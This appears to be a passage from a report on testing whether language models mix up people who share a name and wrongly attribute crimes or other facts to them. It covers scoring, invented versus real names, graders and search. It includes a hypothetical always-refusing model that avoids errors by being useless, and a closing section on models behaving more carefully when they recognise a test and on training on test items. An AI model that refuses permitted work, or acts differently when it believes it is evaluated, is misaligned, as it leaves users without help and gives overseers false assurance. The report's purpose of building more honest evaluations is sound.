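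| Model | Right answers | Wrong-person answers | Needless questions | Useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the most famous | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Usually asks when needed | 98 | 2 | 5 | 45 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model never asks a needless question but picks the wrong person in 40% of ambiguous prompts. The second never picks the wrong person but asks for clarification on every clear prompt. Both would score 50% on a measure of whether the model asked at the right time, like the one in CLAMBER. The model that refuses gives no wrong answers and asks no needless questions, so only the count of right answers shows that it is useless.

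We can weight the errors by harm using the penalties from the landlord's case: 1 for any question, 5 for attributing a harmless fact to the wrong person, and 500 for a false criminal record. Suppose 10 of the ambiguous prompts are about criminal records and 40 are about harmless facts. If the first model gets 4 of the 10 and 16 of the 40 wrong, its total penalty is 4 × 500 + 16 × 5 = 2,080. The model that always asks has a total of 100. The selective model asks 50 questions, and if both its errors are about harmless facts, its total is 50 + 2 × 5 = 60.

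If one of those two errors wrongly attributes a criminal conviction to someone, the selective model's total rises to 50 + 5 + 500 = 555, and always asking becomes the better policy. If all 100 prompts had been about harmless facts, always choosing the famous person and always asking would both have totalled 100. The ranking therefore depends on what the prompts are about and on weights that people will dispute, so anyone who publishes a total should also publish the separate counts.

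A test this small can't show that a model is safe. If a model makes no errors on ten prompts about criminal records, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.2%, which matches the 0.998 threshold given earlier, would take about 1,500 independent prompts with no errors.

Repeating the same prompts adds limited information. Żatuchin sent each of 120 prompts to four models five times, but the answers to any one prompt tended to be alike. For the main measure, the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

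### Invented people or real people?

Using invented people in a test makes it clear which answers are right, because the designer knows every fact about them. It also keeps a false accusation from damaging a real person's reputation. Designers should still search the web for each name before the test, because it may belong to a real person, though the search will miss anyone who doesn't appear on the web.

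A model has never seen these people in training, so it can't have learned that one Edrik Vansholme is famous. The test therefore won't show whether a familiar name stops the model from admitting that it doesn't know. It mainly measures how the model handles the documents it receives. Developers could partly address this by training a copy of a model on invented articles, forty about the arsonist and one about the caretaker, and then testing it without documents. Outsiders can do this with open models, but usually not with the systems behind commercial chatbots.

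Using real people's names makes the test more realistic, but the questions can harm those people. A list of prompts such as "Did this person commit arson?" places real names next to crimes. If the researchers publish the list along with the models' false answers, search engines may index it and developers may train models on it. Even a private test sends the names to the company that runs the model.

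A volunteer's consent doesn't cover everyone a test could affect. If the volunteer shares a name with an offender, the offender hasn't agreed to take part, and a failed answer may reveal or invent something about a third person. For damaging claims, the added realism of using real people doesn't justify that risk when invented people can expose the same error.

Tests that use real people are easier to defend when the questions are harmless. Żatuchin's list of 939 real estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers includes only people whose public LinkedIn profile showed that they did the job. Each entry has one source, so removing someone who objects means deleting one line. These people advertise their services, and the models had to recommend someone, not describe anyone's past. Testers could also ask which sports or instruments famous people play, or use historical figures, as *When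 Names Cross Scripts* does.

The one good reason to test a chatbot for damaging claims about a real private person is to check that a correction works. If someone has complained that the chatbot attributes another person's conviction to them, the company should test its correction with both the original question and new wordings. It can do this with the complainant's permission, keep the answers private and delete them afterwards.

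### When search results change

Two models may give different answers because they found different pages. For a fair comparison, every model should search the same saved collection of documents. Testers can then also include invented people without publishing false pages about them on the open web.

A test on a saved collection can't show how a product behaves when it searches the live web, where a new article about the arsonist could change the answer. A separate live test, limited to harmless facts about public figures, should run on several days and save each answer with the pages the model used. Without those pages, a developer can't tell whether a better score came from the model or from the search results.

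The test should also confirm that the model searched the web. Żatuchin first sent OpenAI's model 600 requests through a connection that didn't support web search for that model, so it answered from training alone. After Żatuchin fixed this and repeated the requests, 23% of the model's responses still cited no source.

### Graders that confuse people

Most large tests use a program or a second model to grade the answers, and these graders can also mistake one person for another with the same name. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), a study of search agents, includes grading instructions that supply only the name of the correct answer and the model's reply. If the correct answer were Edrik Vansholme the caretaker and the model meant Edrik Vansholme the arsonist, the grader would see the same name twice and could not spot the error.

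Extra details help only if the grader handles missing ones sensibly. The instructions in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of matching records about people and organisations, are to treat two records as a match if nothing in them conflicts. Under that rule, the darts winner, whose record contains only a name, would match both Vansholmes. The rule may suit detailed records, but a grader of damaging claims needs positive evidence of a match.

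Using a stronger model as the grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) tested eight models on the records of researchers who share names. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76, where guessing scores 50. A reference list compiled by a model can also contain mistakes. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), people checked 100 cases where a system had matched an alternative name to an existing entry and found 9 errors.

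Simple grading programs also make systematic errors. Żatuchin's name matcher couldn't recognise names that begin with a capital letter outside the basic English alphabet. One car seller in the Baltic countries appeared in 19 responses and scored zero every time. An error like this could make a model look safer for some nationalities than for others only because the grader missed the model's mistakes.

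Giving each invented person facts that nobody else in the collection has, such as a four-year sentence or a job at a particular school, can make grading easier. The grader would receive a separate record for each person and have to quote the words that link a fact to one of them. Before the test, the designer should give the grader deliberately wrong answers, including one that swaps the two Vansholmes' histories and one that calls Corrowby the poisoner. People should then read every answer that contains a damaging claim, plus a sample of the rest. The sample is needed even when the automatic results look good, because Chiang and Lee found that automatic grading gave Llama-2-13b-chat a D-FActScore of 86.4%, eight points above the human score.

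If part of the test has models sort pages by person, B-cubed with extra weight on precision could grade that part.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave more carefully if it can tell what a test is about. Adding notices and sample answers more than doubled Qwen1.5 72B's score on WhoQA. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, five models declined to decide on all ten questions that scholars haven't settled, but the instructions stated that the questions were unsettled. The researchers rightly take this as a sign that the models can decline, not that they would notice the uncertainty themselves.

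The proposed test's instructions should never mention shared names. The test should place the question inside an ordinary task, such as drafting a reply to a rental applicant, and include many tasks where names pose no difficulty. Unusual invented names could reveal that the model is being tested, so the test should also use plausible names, after checking them, and vary the jobs, towns and crimes.

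Developers may also train on the test questions, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web. Test designers can publish some examples, keep most of the test private, and create new people and documents for each round. If a model does much better on the published examples than on the new ones, it has probably learned the examples rather than how to tell apart people who share a name. It would also help to ask the same questions both in a bare quiz and within a long conversation with a landlord about deposits and references. A model that asks for the applicant's town only in the quiz would still be likely to give a real landlord the wrong person's record.
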